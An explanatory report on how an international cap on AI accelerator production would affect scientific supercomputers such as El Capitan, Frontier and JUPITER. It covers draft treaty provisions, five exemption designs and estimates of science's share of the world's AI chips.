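# Supercomputers and scientific computing under a cap on AI accelerator production

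## What scientific supercomputers do and what a production cap would restrict

A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers that work on one problem at the same time. Scientists use these machines mainly to simulate things that are too large or too dangerous for an experiment, such as the climate or the inside of a nuclear weapon. Most of the fastest supercomputers now do the bulk of their arithmetic on the kinds of chips also used to train AI models. If governments agreed to limit how many of those chips the world makes, the limit would affect laboratories, weather centres and universities as well as AI companies.

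### The machine and the people who run it

Each of the smaller computers, called a node, has its own memory and one or more central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that also run laptops. Newer machines add accelerators, chips that do a narrower range of arithmetic much faster. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers developed to draw video game graphics. Argonne National Laboratory's *Science 101* lists data processing and AI as the GPU's main uses in a supercomputer. An AI accelerator is any chip whose design favours the matrix arithmetic used in AI, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs.

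A fast network called the interconnect joins the nodes. In a weather simulation, each node might compute one patch of the atmosphere. At every time step it needs the latest results from neighboring patches, so a slow network would leave the processors idle.

Many users share the machine, most of them remotely. *Getting Started with Supercomputing*, a guide from the Australian centre Pawsey, describes how they use it. The centre first approves a user's project and grants it an allocation, a set amount of machine time. The user then logs in, specifies which program to run and how many nodes it needs, and submits this job to the scheduler, a program that starts jobs from a priority list as nodes become free.

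Governments own most of the largest machines. The US Department of Energy has Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne in Illinois and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California. Europe's fastest, JUPITER, is at the Jülich research centre in Germany. The European Union's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, paid for half of it and two German ministries paid for the rest. Germany's climate computing centre and the University of Bristol run smaller machines. Companies also own some very large ones. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the June edition of a twice-yearly ranking, the Italian oil and gas company Eni holds two of the top ten places and Microsoft holds one. Anyone writing a rule for "scientific" machines will have to decide whether it covers Eni's.

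### Three things they compute

Climate models divide the air and sea into a grid and calculate how each cell changes over time. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes a run of ICON, a weather and climate model, that covers the whole coupled Earth system at 1.25 km, with a 13-month simulation planned on the Swiss machine Alps and on JUPITER. Modellers use such fine grids to represent clouds. Large thunderclouds appear in a model only when its cells are a few kilometres wide, and smaller clouds need cells of a few hundred metres. *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (2024) estimates that each doubling of horizontal resolution takes 8 to 16 times as much computing. Doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples the number of cells and requires time steps about half as long, and modellers may want thinner layers as well. Going from 10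 km to 1.25 km takes three doublings, so it requires at least 512 times as much computing.

The standard tool in materials science is density functional theory, which calculates how electrons bind atoms together. The computation required normally grows with the cube of the number of atoms, which has kept most calculations to a few thousand atoms at best. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. The method's developers used LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, to simulate 11 million atoms where lithium metal meets the electrolyte in a solid-state battery. They could follow the reaction between the metal and the electrolyte atom by atom, and the result agreed with laboratory spectroscopy.

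El Capitan exists to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States no longer explodes warheads to test them, so the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the stockpile, relies on simulation to judge whether ageing weapons remain safe and would still work. According to the Department of Energy's *Supercomputing*, detailed three-dimensional simulations that used to take weeks take hours on El Capitan. A government would probably be less willing to give up this use under a treaty, or to show it to a foreign inspector, than any other.

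### Precision and speed

Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, which consist of a limited number of digits and the position of the point. Adding or multiplying two of these numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Double precision (FP64) uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Low precision means 16 bits or fewer, and a 16-bit number keeps only about three digits.

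Many simulations rely on double precision because small rounding errors can pile up over millions of time steps. AI training can use lower precision because it adjusts billions of numbers by small, noisy amounts, and a little extra rounding noise rarely matters. Low-precision arithmetic needs less circuitry and moves less data, so the same chip can do far more of it per second.

AI chips also contain matrix units, which multiply small matrices directly in hardware. Nvidia calls its version tensor cores. AI training consists largely of matrix multiplication, but scientific programs use these units too. Each accelerator in Frontier holds two GPUs, and each GPU peaks at 23.9 trillion double-precision operations a second on its ordinary units and 47.9 trillion on its matrix units. Removing the matrix units to make the chip useless for AI would also halve its peak double-precision speed.

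The TOP500 list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that times the solution of one enormous set of linear equations in double precision. A machine is exascale if it performs at least 10^18 operations a second (1 exaflop/s) on HPL. LineShine is the fastest of the five exascale machines, at 2.198 exaflop/s, and the other four are El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER.

Speeds at different precisions are not comparable, but press releases mix them freely. HPL-MxP, a variant of the HPL benchmark, lets a machine do most of the work in low precision and then correct the answer. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s that way, about nine times its HPL score. JUPITER scores 1.000 exaflop/s on HPL, while EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) advertises "up to 80 ExaFLOP/s AI performance", a peak figure for 8-bit arithmetic on matrices in which many entries are zero. AI capacity is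 usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

### Total FLOP and FLOP per second

FLOP/s measures how fast a machine works, and total FLOP measures how much work a job takes. The reference page *El Capitan* records that the machine's first ranked HPL run, in 2024, lasted 6,306 seconds at 1.742 exaflop/s. Multiplying the two gives a total of about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A slower machine would take longer to do the same work.

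For training an AI model the relation is

time = total FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the job really achieves. It depends heavily on the kind of work. On HPCG, a benchmark that imitates the scattered memory access of many real simulations, El Capitan gets 0.6 per cent of its theoretical peak, because the processors spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times once it has arrived, so AI training does much better.

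A university group with 48 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would need about six days to train a model that takes 10^22 FLOP. Together the chips deliver 48 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the run takes roughly 527,000 seconds. A run that needs 100 times as many FLOP would take about 20 months on the same chips. With 4,800 chips it would again take about six days, if utilisation stayed at 40 per cent.

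### From CPUs to GPUs

To save electricity, the Department of Energy began using GPUs for scientific computing in 2012, before AI companies bought them in bulk. The department estimates that a GPU uses about a tenth as much energy as a CPU for the same computing, which saves many megawatts at exascale.

The switch took years of work on software. From 2016 to 2024 the Exascale Computing Project supported more than 1,000 researchers, who adapted scientific programs to the new machines. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had to prepare Trilinos, a collection of mathematical software with about five million lines of code, for El Capitan. Sandia News, the laboratory's newspaper, reports that AMD, which makes El Capitan's chips, released new versions of its GPU software almost every week for long stretches. Each time, the engineers had to rebuild Trilinos and check that its solvers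 still reached the right answers.

The table lists the accelerators in the four exascale machines that have them. The accelerator numbers come from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* and, for JUPITER, the kilometre-scale climate paper. The speeds come from the June 2026 ranking.

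| Machine | Accelerator | Number | HPL speed (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A (CPU and GPU in one package) | 44,544 | 1.809 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 39,424 | 1.353 |
| Aurora | Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 | 63,744 | 1.012 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia GH200 (CPU joined to a GPU of the H100's generation) | 23,536 | 1.000 |

All four chips have matrix units, so a cap that covered data-centre GPUs would leave science no obvious refuge with another manufacturer.

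Centres might be able to use CPU-only machines instead, though. In June 2026, 223 of the 500 ranked systems had no accelerators, including the fastest. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes that machine as a CPU-only design built around a custom Chinese processor with 304 cores. It does 52 billion operations a second per watt on HPL, against about 55 billion for Frontier, so the tenfold energy advantage the department claims for GPUs does not hold against this CPU. However, few centres could simply order such a processor, and the comparison does not show that ordinary CPUs are as efficient.

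### What a production cap is

A production cap is an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators the world's factories may make in a year. It would be meant to slow or prevent frontier training, which is the training of a general AI model with computation near the largest amount used so far. The term is unrelated to Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Limiting chips could work because, by the formula above, a run of a given size takes longer with fewer chips, and with few enough it takes too long to be worth starting.

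Two other kinds of limit serve the same purpose. A training threshold requires monitoring of training runs above a set amount of total FLOP, or makes them illegal. El Capitan could still run warhead simulations of any size under such a rule, since they are not training runs, but somebody would have to check what the machine was running. A limit on cluster size restricts how many accelerators an owner may connect. JUPITER would break a strict limit whatever it computed, while the university group with 48 chips might stay within it.

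A production cap applies before a chip has an owner or a purpose. This appeals to negotiators because counting chips at the factory is easier than inspecting computations in thousands of data centres. But it also means the cap affects science, because no one can tell from a chip on the production line where it will end up. El Capitan and Eni's newest machine both use the MI300A. Microsoft's cloud system uses H100s, as does a small machine at Livermore, which has 112 of them.

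Existing machines would keep running under a cap, but centres that wanted to replace or enlarge them would have to compete for a smaller supply of accelerators. Science is already in a weak position in that market. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) describes AI data centres absorbing new hardware while traditional supercomputers "take a back seat".

A cap's effect on science would also depend on how "AI accelerator" was defined. A definition by chip type could exempt LineShine's processors, since they are CPUs. But LineShine and JUPITER have almost the same score on the HPL-MxP benchmark, 7.92 exaflop/s. HPL-MxP is not AI training, and LineShine draws well over twice as much power as JUPITER, but the similar scores suggest that a definition by chip type could miss machines with considerable low-precision capacity. A definition by low-precision speed would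 cover more of those machines, but also more scientific hardware.

No production cap is in force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an international agreement with rules for AI chips, but no country has adopted it. The effect on science would therefore depend on how a cap was designed. An exemption is any rule, with or without monitoring, that lets scientific users have accelerators the cap would otherwise deny them. How much an exemption would weaken the cap depends partly on the share of the world's chips that science uses. Negotiators would also need to know whether they could define scientific users narrowly enough to exempt them, and whether anyone could then keep the exempt machines from being used for frontier training.

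Owners often have several purposes for one supercomputer, so purpose alone does not determine whether a cap would restrict it. For example, EuroHPC JU promotes JUPITER for both weather and climate forecasts and multilingual European language models.

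## How draft agreements and existing rules treat scientific machines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest draft of an agreement that could cap chip production. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce them, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The draft has no exemption for scientific supercomputers. Their owners could run any simulation they liked, but they would be subject to inspection and would have no special claim on new chips.

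### Training limits and simulation

Article IV limits training runs by total FLOP. Anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must give inspectors access to the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 limit a little below what leading models of mid-2025 had used (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and call these thresholds best guesses.

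Simulation escapes these limits because Article II defines a training run as a computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". The climate model ICON has no such parameters. It calculates each state of the air and sea from the previous one, and warhead simulations work forward in the same way. El Capitan's first ranked HPL run used about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in under two hours, which is over the monitoring threshold. A training run of that size would have needed approval from two governments' inspectors, but HPL needs none because it solves linear equations rather than training an AI.

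Some scientific work comes closer to meeting the definition. Many weather centres prepare a forecast by adjusting their estimate of the current atmosphere until it fits the observations, using gradients much as AI developers do in training. This falls outside the definition only because temperatures and winds are not an AI's parameters. The commentary acknowledges that the draft's definition of AI is "possibly too broad", so a weather service would want written clarification of whether this method counts. A forecasting model that learns from past weather is plainly an AI, and training it would count.

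Paragraph 4 of Article IV lets the technical body grant carve-outs, even above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director deems safe. Either the United States or China could veto a carve-out. Simulation needs no carve-out because the limit is on training. A weather service that wanted to train an unusually large forecasting model could apply under the provision for other safe uses. Article VIII, which restricts AI research, explicitly permits and encourages specialised work in climate modelling and materials science, but neither provision entitles a laboratory to hardware.

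### Scientific machines as covered clusters

The draft regulates machines separately from training runs. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as any connected set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. The listed examples include "every supercomputer". One reason for the limit is that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the thresholds should leave out most household and personal use. They would still cover research groups with larger machines, such as the university group in the earlier example, whose 48 H100s are three times the limit.

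The phrase "every supercomputer" is broader than the definition it illustrates, which covers only AI chips. LineShine has no AI chips in the usual sense, but the commentary leans towards covering it anyway. Scher and colleagues choose not to distinguish AI chips from other chips, and want any hardware above the limit monitored if its owner could configure it to train or run AI.

Article V would require each country to register its clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where they exist, and to update the register every 90 days. The technical body would need 14 days' notice before a chip is moved, and a broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, but an appendix would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, including the 112-chip machine at Livermore, into larger monitored facilities. Owners would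 keep their chips and use them remotely. Most supercomputer users already work this way, so for many groups the move would be more a nuisance than a loss, but it would be a loss for a weapons laboratory.

Under the same article, countries should avoid housing AI chips with other computing hardware, because mixed sites are harder to inspect. Scientific centres often house the two together, and El Capitan's MI300A combines a CPU and a GPU in one package. According to the commentary, the separation is not strictly necessary.

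Article VII, on checking how chips are used, comes closest to dealing with non-AI work. It allows the technical body to restrict the numerical precision of chips in order to tell AI from non-AI workloads. Simulations that run entirely in double precision could probably still run under that restriction. The article also allows limits on the bandwidth between chips, since training needs far more of it than inference (running a finished model). Such a limit would badly slow atmospheric simulations, because each node needs its neighbours' results at every time step. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a machine by any method, the owner must switch it off, with no exception for weather services.

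Under Paragraph 5, the technical body would adapt its methods to how likely a facility is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security, so El Capitan might get automated checks and few foreign visitors. The commentary is about military and intelligence data centres, but a climate centre could argue for lighter oversight because it does little AI work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in treatment might look unfair.

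The withdrawal clause, Article XV, may be the hardest for a nuclear power to accept. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and then remove or permanently disable all its covered clusters. Covered clusters include every supercomputer, so the United States would have to give up El Capitan to leave.

### Where new chips would come from

The production cap is in a single optional paragraph, Article VI.7. It lets the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. The limit is meant to prevent breakout, in which a country leaves or breaks the agreement and races to achieve what it forbids before others can react. It should leave room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The draft does not specify who approves applications or how buyers would share the supply.

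Replacing an old machine with one that has a similar number of chips seems to be allowed under that wording. But Article VIII restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so the replacement might bring little of the usual gain in speed. Climate modellers who want 512 times as much computing, to go from 10 km to 1.25 km resolution, would need better algorithms, many more of the chips that the cap makes scarce, or CPUs. Article VI leaves trade in advanced non-AI chips between members unrestricted, so a CPU-based machine like LineShine might avoid the cap even if inspectors monitored it afterwards.

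### Other proposals

Like the Institute, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production limits. The paper, by a group of mostly independent researchers, recommends that governments allocate production quotas to their chipmakers. It models this system on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, based on projections of legitimate use.

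The analogy with drug quotas is more useful for science than Al Ramiah and colleagues make it. A drug quota is based on what the agency expects legitimate users to need, so the total already includes hospitals' morphine. A chip quota set the same way would include what weather centres need, and they would not need an exemption afterwards. The proposal does not set its quota this way and has no separate provision for science. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider capping how many chips can communicate during a training run, which would apply to supercomputers too if engineers built the cap into the chips or cables.

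*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above a computing threshold. The treaty text defines "advanced hardware" as chips that "can be used to build" such systems. This definition doesn't depend on the chips' owner or purpose, so it would cover Frontier's chips as well as a technology company's. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) restates the Institute's scheme and would permit some training runs, such as those that are small or in narrow, safe domains, but it also has no special category for scientific machines.

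### Two legal precedents

Lawmakers have exempted research from earlier rules with other aims. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Neither exclusion would matter for a climate simulation, because the Act regulates AI rather than computers.

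The exclusion works because the Act's ordinary obligations still apply once a university puts a model on the market, whatever it built before then. An agreement meant to keep dangerous models from existing would have to apply earlier, because a laboratory that trained one purely for research would already have defeated the agreement's purpose. The wording is therefore a poor template for a cap, although it shows that legislators can agree on a research exclusion.

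In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have limited how many AI chips most countries could import. An exception for small orders would have let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year (about 1,700 H100s, at 15,824 units each) without a licence or a deduction from its country's limit. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not use it. The White House expected universities, medical institutions and research organisations to be typical beneficiaries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

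This exception depended on the size of the order, whether or not the buyer was doing science. Size is easy to check, but a limit based on it could restrict harmless machines and exempt risky ones. The Swiss machine Alps has more than 10,000 GH200s, about six years' allowance, and Switzerland was not among the allies the rule exempted from its limits. An order of 1,700 H100s, which the US government considered small, would reach the Institute's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about seven days, on the draft's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. That order is also over a hundred times the size of the largest cluster the Institute would leave unmonitored.

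### Five designs

A negotiator who wanted to provide for science under a production cap could choose between five basic designs, or combine them.

| Design | Rule | Nearest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| By owner | Listed laboratories, weather services and universities may buy outside the cap | None in the drafts above |
| By purpose | Buyers may have extra chips for named uses, such as forecasting | The AI Act's research exclusion |
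| By hardware | The cap leaves out chips that are poor at training AI | The Institute's free trade in non-AI chips |
| By quota | Science gets a fixed number or share of each year's chips | The Diffusion Rule's small orders; US drug quotas |
| Monitored use | Science gets no exemption but may simulate freely under inspection | The Institute's Articles V and VII |

Exemption by owner is the easiest to check, since it is public knowledge who runs a laboratory such as Oak Ridge. It would exclude Eni, even if Eni ran the same kind of simulation as a national laboratory, but cover JUPITER, which EuroHPC JU promotes for language models as well as climate. JUPITER is not unusual in having both uses. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Britain's ARCHER2, CSD3 and Isambard-AI under scientific supercomputing and describes them as providing both scientific and AI capacity.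 A government that wanted more AI chips could therefore order them through a laboratory.

Exempting machines by purpose fits the reason for having an exemption, but a supercomputer's scheduler starts new jobs all day, each with its own purpose. Someone would have to monitor the jobs, so the exemption would depend on the same inspections as monitored use. Telling a simulation from a training run is easier than judging the training runs that scientists do themselves. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledges the difficulty of distinguishing benign AI work from dangerous AI work.

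If an agreement exempted chips by hardware type, inspectors would not need to monitor them after they left the factory. But a manufacturer would have to design a chip with fast double precision and slow low precision for a small group of customers. CPUs are the available alternative, but exempting them would also exempt machines like LineShine, whatever their low-precision capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers excluding incapable hardware from monitoring, but warns that progress in distributed training, which splits one run between several sites, may make even small clusters useful in combination. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, so a chip that was safe to exempt when the agreement was signed might not stay safe for the life of a supercomputer.

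A quota fits a production cap most naturally because it deals with supply. It also limits the possible damage, since even if every exempt chip were diverted, the loss would be no larger than the quota. But it does not determine which laboratories get the chips or what they do with them, and a generous quota could allow a large number of chips. If a hundred universities each used the Diffusion Rule's full allowance for one year, they would together own 170,000 H100s.

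Monitored use avoids the need to define science. Eni and Oak Ridge would follow the same rules, and neither would have to prove the merit of its work. But monitoring alone is not an exemption, because it provides no chips beyond the cap. Laboratories would still compete for a reduced supply with companies that run existing AI models, which the Institute's draft allows. Monitoring makes most sense together with a quota that reserves chips for science, with inspectors checking how the machines are used.

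That combination is only as effective as the inspections, and no treaty text can show that they would work. Scher and colleagues write that their historical precedents demonstrate feasibility, not effectiveness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that international proposals of this kind, including the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, depend on technical mechanisms, such as metering computation on the chip, that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

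### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can argue that the cap is not aimed at simulation. Forecasts and new battery materials benefit people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and if science uses a small share of the world's accelerators, exempting it should weaken the cap only slightly. Governments might also sign more readily if the cap did not affect their weather services. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries accepted limits on weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Al Ramiah and colleagues think AI policy could draw on a similar bargain.

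However, even a small share of chips can be dangerous when the total is very large. Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the total. This is a good argument against exempting scientific machines from inspection, but a weaker one against giving science extra chips that remain under inspection.

Opponents can also point out that the exempt machines would be among the most capable. On the draft's assumptions, JUPITER's 23,536 accelerators could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve hours. Barnett puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, and El Capitan and JUPITER both fall between those figures. A defender of the exemption could answer that diverting these machines to AI training would be hard to hide, because they are well known, immovable and busy with many users' jobs. This is only partly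 reassuring, since centres sometimes close their machines for maintenance and a twelve-hour closure would not look unusual.

Inspection cannot stop a government from leaving the agreement openly and using its laboratories' chips the next day. Every exempt chip therefore shortens breakout time a little, even if its owner is honest. The stated purpose of the Institute's cap is to prevent that. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, but judged that longer breakout times were not clearly worth losing everything the chips do. One could make the same judgement for science, provided that commercial data centres hold many times more chips than laboratories.

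Someone would also have to draw up the list of exempt laboratories. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips ahead of a ban or keep their military data centres out of any tracking, and an exemption would give them a seemingly legitimate way to do both. Each government knows its own laboratories best and has a strong incentive to list many of them. The coalition could insist on approving each one, but under the Institute's draft the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep a third country's weather centre off the list.

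## Counts of how much AI hardware science uses

El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, JUPITER and the Swiss machine Alps together hold about a third of one per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. All publicly owned machines probably hold 1 to 2 per cent, though that estimate is much less certain. Both shares are falling because companies buy chips faster than governments do. But under a strict production cap, the same scientific purchases could take up a tenth or more of a year's chip output.

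### Five machines against the world's stock

A machine's size in H100-equivalents is its number of accelerators times the peak 16-bit speed of each, divided by 989 trillion operations per second. The peak speeds below are the makers' published figures for the accelerators' matrix units.

| Machine | Accelerators | Peak 16-bit speed of each (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
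| Aurora | 63,744 | 839 | 54,100 |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 981 | 44,200 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 989 | 23,500 |
| Frontier | 39,424 | 383 | 15,300 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 989 | 10,800 |
| Total | 182,000 | | about 148,000 |

Aurora ranks first in this count, although El Capitan is nearly twice as fast on the HPL benchmark. The count uses peak speeds because comparable figures exist for almost every chip, but peak speeds are only a rough guide to what a machine can do.

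The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of the world total of AI accelerators. Its *AI Chip Sales* uses company revenues, prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many accelerators the big designers have sold. The quarterly figures released in January 2026 add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to September 2025. By the end of 2025 the total had reached about 20 million, of which Epoch AI thinks about 16 million were running.

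Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate applies to the September 2025 total, the world had about 43 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026, and the five machines made up 0.34 per cent of them.

That share could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent if the world total is as uncertain as Epoch's estimates for single chip types. The 90 per cent ranges for those estimates mostly run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Counting only chips that are running would raise the estimated share to about 0.43 per cent, if a fifth of the chips sold are still waiting to be installed, as they were at the end of 2025.

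Epoch also measures H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. This makes no difference for most recent chips, which, like the H100, run twice as fast when the number of bits halves. Frontier's MI250X doesn't, so Frontier counts for half as much and the five-machine total drops to about 140,000. Epoch leaves out Intel, which made Aurora's chips, but adding Aurora's chips would barely change Epoch's total of 43 million.

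The share has fallen quickly. At the end of 2024, before JUPITER was complete, the other four machines held about 1.8 per cent of the total Epoch had counted. Those machines are the same size now, but the total has grown about sixfold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships the capacity of all five scientific machines in about a week.

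### Public machines as a whole

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to list large AI machines across all types of owner. They searched company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and Epoch's records of notable AI models, then looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date. A machine qualified if it contained AI chips on one continuous site and, when it started work, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI machine. They found 501 machines from 2019 to early 2025 and added 225 older ones.

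The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge with 27,648 GPUs. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 GPUs and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Over those years, companies' share of the capacity in the dataset rose from 40 per cent to 80 per cent, and the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. The leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

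Governments and universities almost certainly own far less than a fifth of the world's AI chips, although this could be read as saying they own nearly that much. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. They believe the distribution is broadly representative, but warn that coverage varies between sectors. It is hard to see how the data could be representative of the share that governments and universities own.

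A fifth of the March 2025 stock would have been about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, thirteen times the capacity of the five machines in the table. The dataset probably includes most large public machines and misses most company ones, because public laboratories announce their machines and submit them to the TOP500, while companies often do neither.

If the count includes all the large public machines, they make up less than 20 per cent of the 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity that it covers, or at most 2 to 4 per cent of the world total. In March 2025 that was at most 190,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents. If public capacity has since grown 1.9-fold a year, like the leading public machines, it would now be between 0.5 and 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 to 2 per cent of the present world stock. That growth rate may be too high, since JUPITER is the only one of the five machines to have arrived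 since March 2025.

"Public" is also an imperfect stand-in for "scientific". It takes in government machines built mainly for AI and leaves out Eni's.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The remaining 29 per cent includes science, along with Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and AI developers that own their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no complete breakdown of these smaller owners, so it does not give science's share.

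### Universities

Few university clusters are large enough for the dataset. One per cent of Colossus was about 2,000 H100s, and many research groups have a handful of GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use, which was typically a few GPUs for days or weeks at a time. In the paper's tests of such hardware, a billion-parameter language model that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days took 18 days on four. The survey is small and covers people who train AI models, so it is weak evidence about chemists or climate scientists.

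National schemes give researchers access to AI hardware beyond what their campus owns. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on machines that federal agencies and companies contribute. Much of this hardware is already counted under its owners. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s of its own, or about 0.01 per cent of the world's stock.

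Universities matter more for the number of sites inspectors would have to cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would register any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. A group would need 51 of Nvidia's A100s, the standard data-centre GPU before the H100, to exceed that limit, but only seven of the newer B200s, which Epoch rates at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Manufacturers commonly sell B200s in servers of eight, so a department that bought one such server would exceed the limit.

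There is no census of campus clusters that exceed the draft's 16-chip limit. The United States has 187 universities in the top research category of the Carnegie Classification, a standard grouping of American colleges. If each had one such cluster averaging 100 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have 187 more sites to register, which together would hold about 0.04 per cent of the world's capacity. Raising the limit would avoid most of those inspections and reduce coverage only slightly, but the limit is also meant to stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones.

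### Yearly purchases

A production cap restricts new chips, so science's share of each year's sales matters more to negotiators than its share of the existing stock. That share varies widely from year to year because laboratories buy one very large machine and then nothing comparable for years. El Capitan and Alps, which both joined the TOP500's top ten in 2024, together account for about 1 per cent of Epoch's figure for the computing capacity sold that year. JUPITER, the only one of the five to reach full size in 2025, accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the 2025 figure.

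The choice of measure also changes the answer. For El Capitan and Alps in 2024, using Epoch's average price for each chip and treating a GH200 as an H100, the shares are:

| Measure | The two machines | World sales in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 54,900 | 5.3 million | 1.0% |
| Number of chips | 55,300 | 8.5 million | 0.7% |
| Spending on chips | $0.57 billion | $108 billion | 0.5% |

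The share by number is lower because the world total includes many weak chips, such as Amazon's first-generation accelerators. The share by spending is lower still because El Capitan's MI300A chips were cheap. Epoch puts their price at $6,700 each, compared with $25,000 for an H100, which has about the same 16-bit speed. If governments auctioned production under a cap, laboratories used to paying that little would bid against companies that pay several times as much for the same capacity.

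Scientific computing can still account for a large share of a particular chip's sales. Epoch estimates that AMD sold about 110,000 MI300As in 2024, and the 44,544 in El Capitan would be 40 per cent of them. A manufacturer with a limited production quota might well replace such a chip with one that earns more from AI companies. Exempting a percentage of output for science would not help laboratories much if nobody made the chip they needed.

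### How large a quota would have to be

If science now buys a share s of the world's output, and a cap cuts output by a fraction c, keeping up the same rate of purchase takes

share of capped output = s / (1 − c)

Halving output doubles the share, and a 90 per cent cut multiplies it by ten.

The five machines entered service over about four years, an average of 37,000 H100-equivalents a year. World sales in the year to autumn 2026 were roughly 26.5 million (the difference between the two stock estimates above), so the average is 0.14 per cent of present output. If the stock in all public machines is 0.5 to 1 million and grows 1.9-fold a year, purchases for them are roughly 1 to 2 per cent of output.

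| Buyers | Share of present output | Share if output halves | Share if output falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five machines, on average | 0.14% | 0.28% | 1.4% |
| All public machines, lower estimate | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| All public machines, upper estimate | 2% | 4% | 20% |

A quota for the largest laboratories therefore looks small enough to allow even under a severe cap. A quota for every public machine would be a serious concession under that cap, especially if governments used it for their own AI projects.

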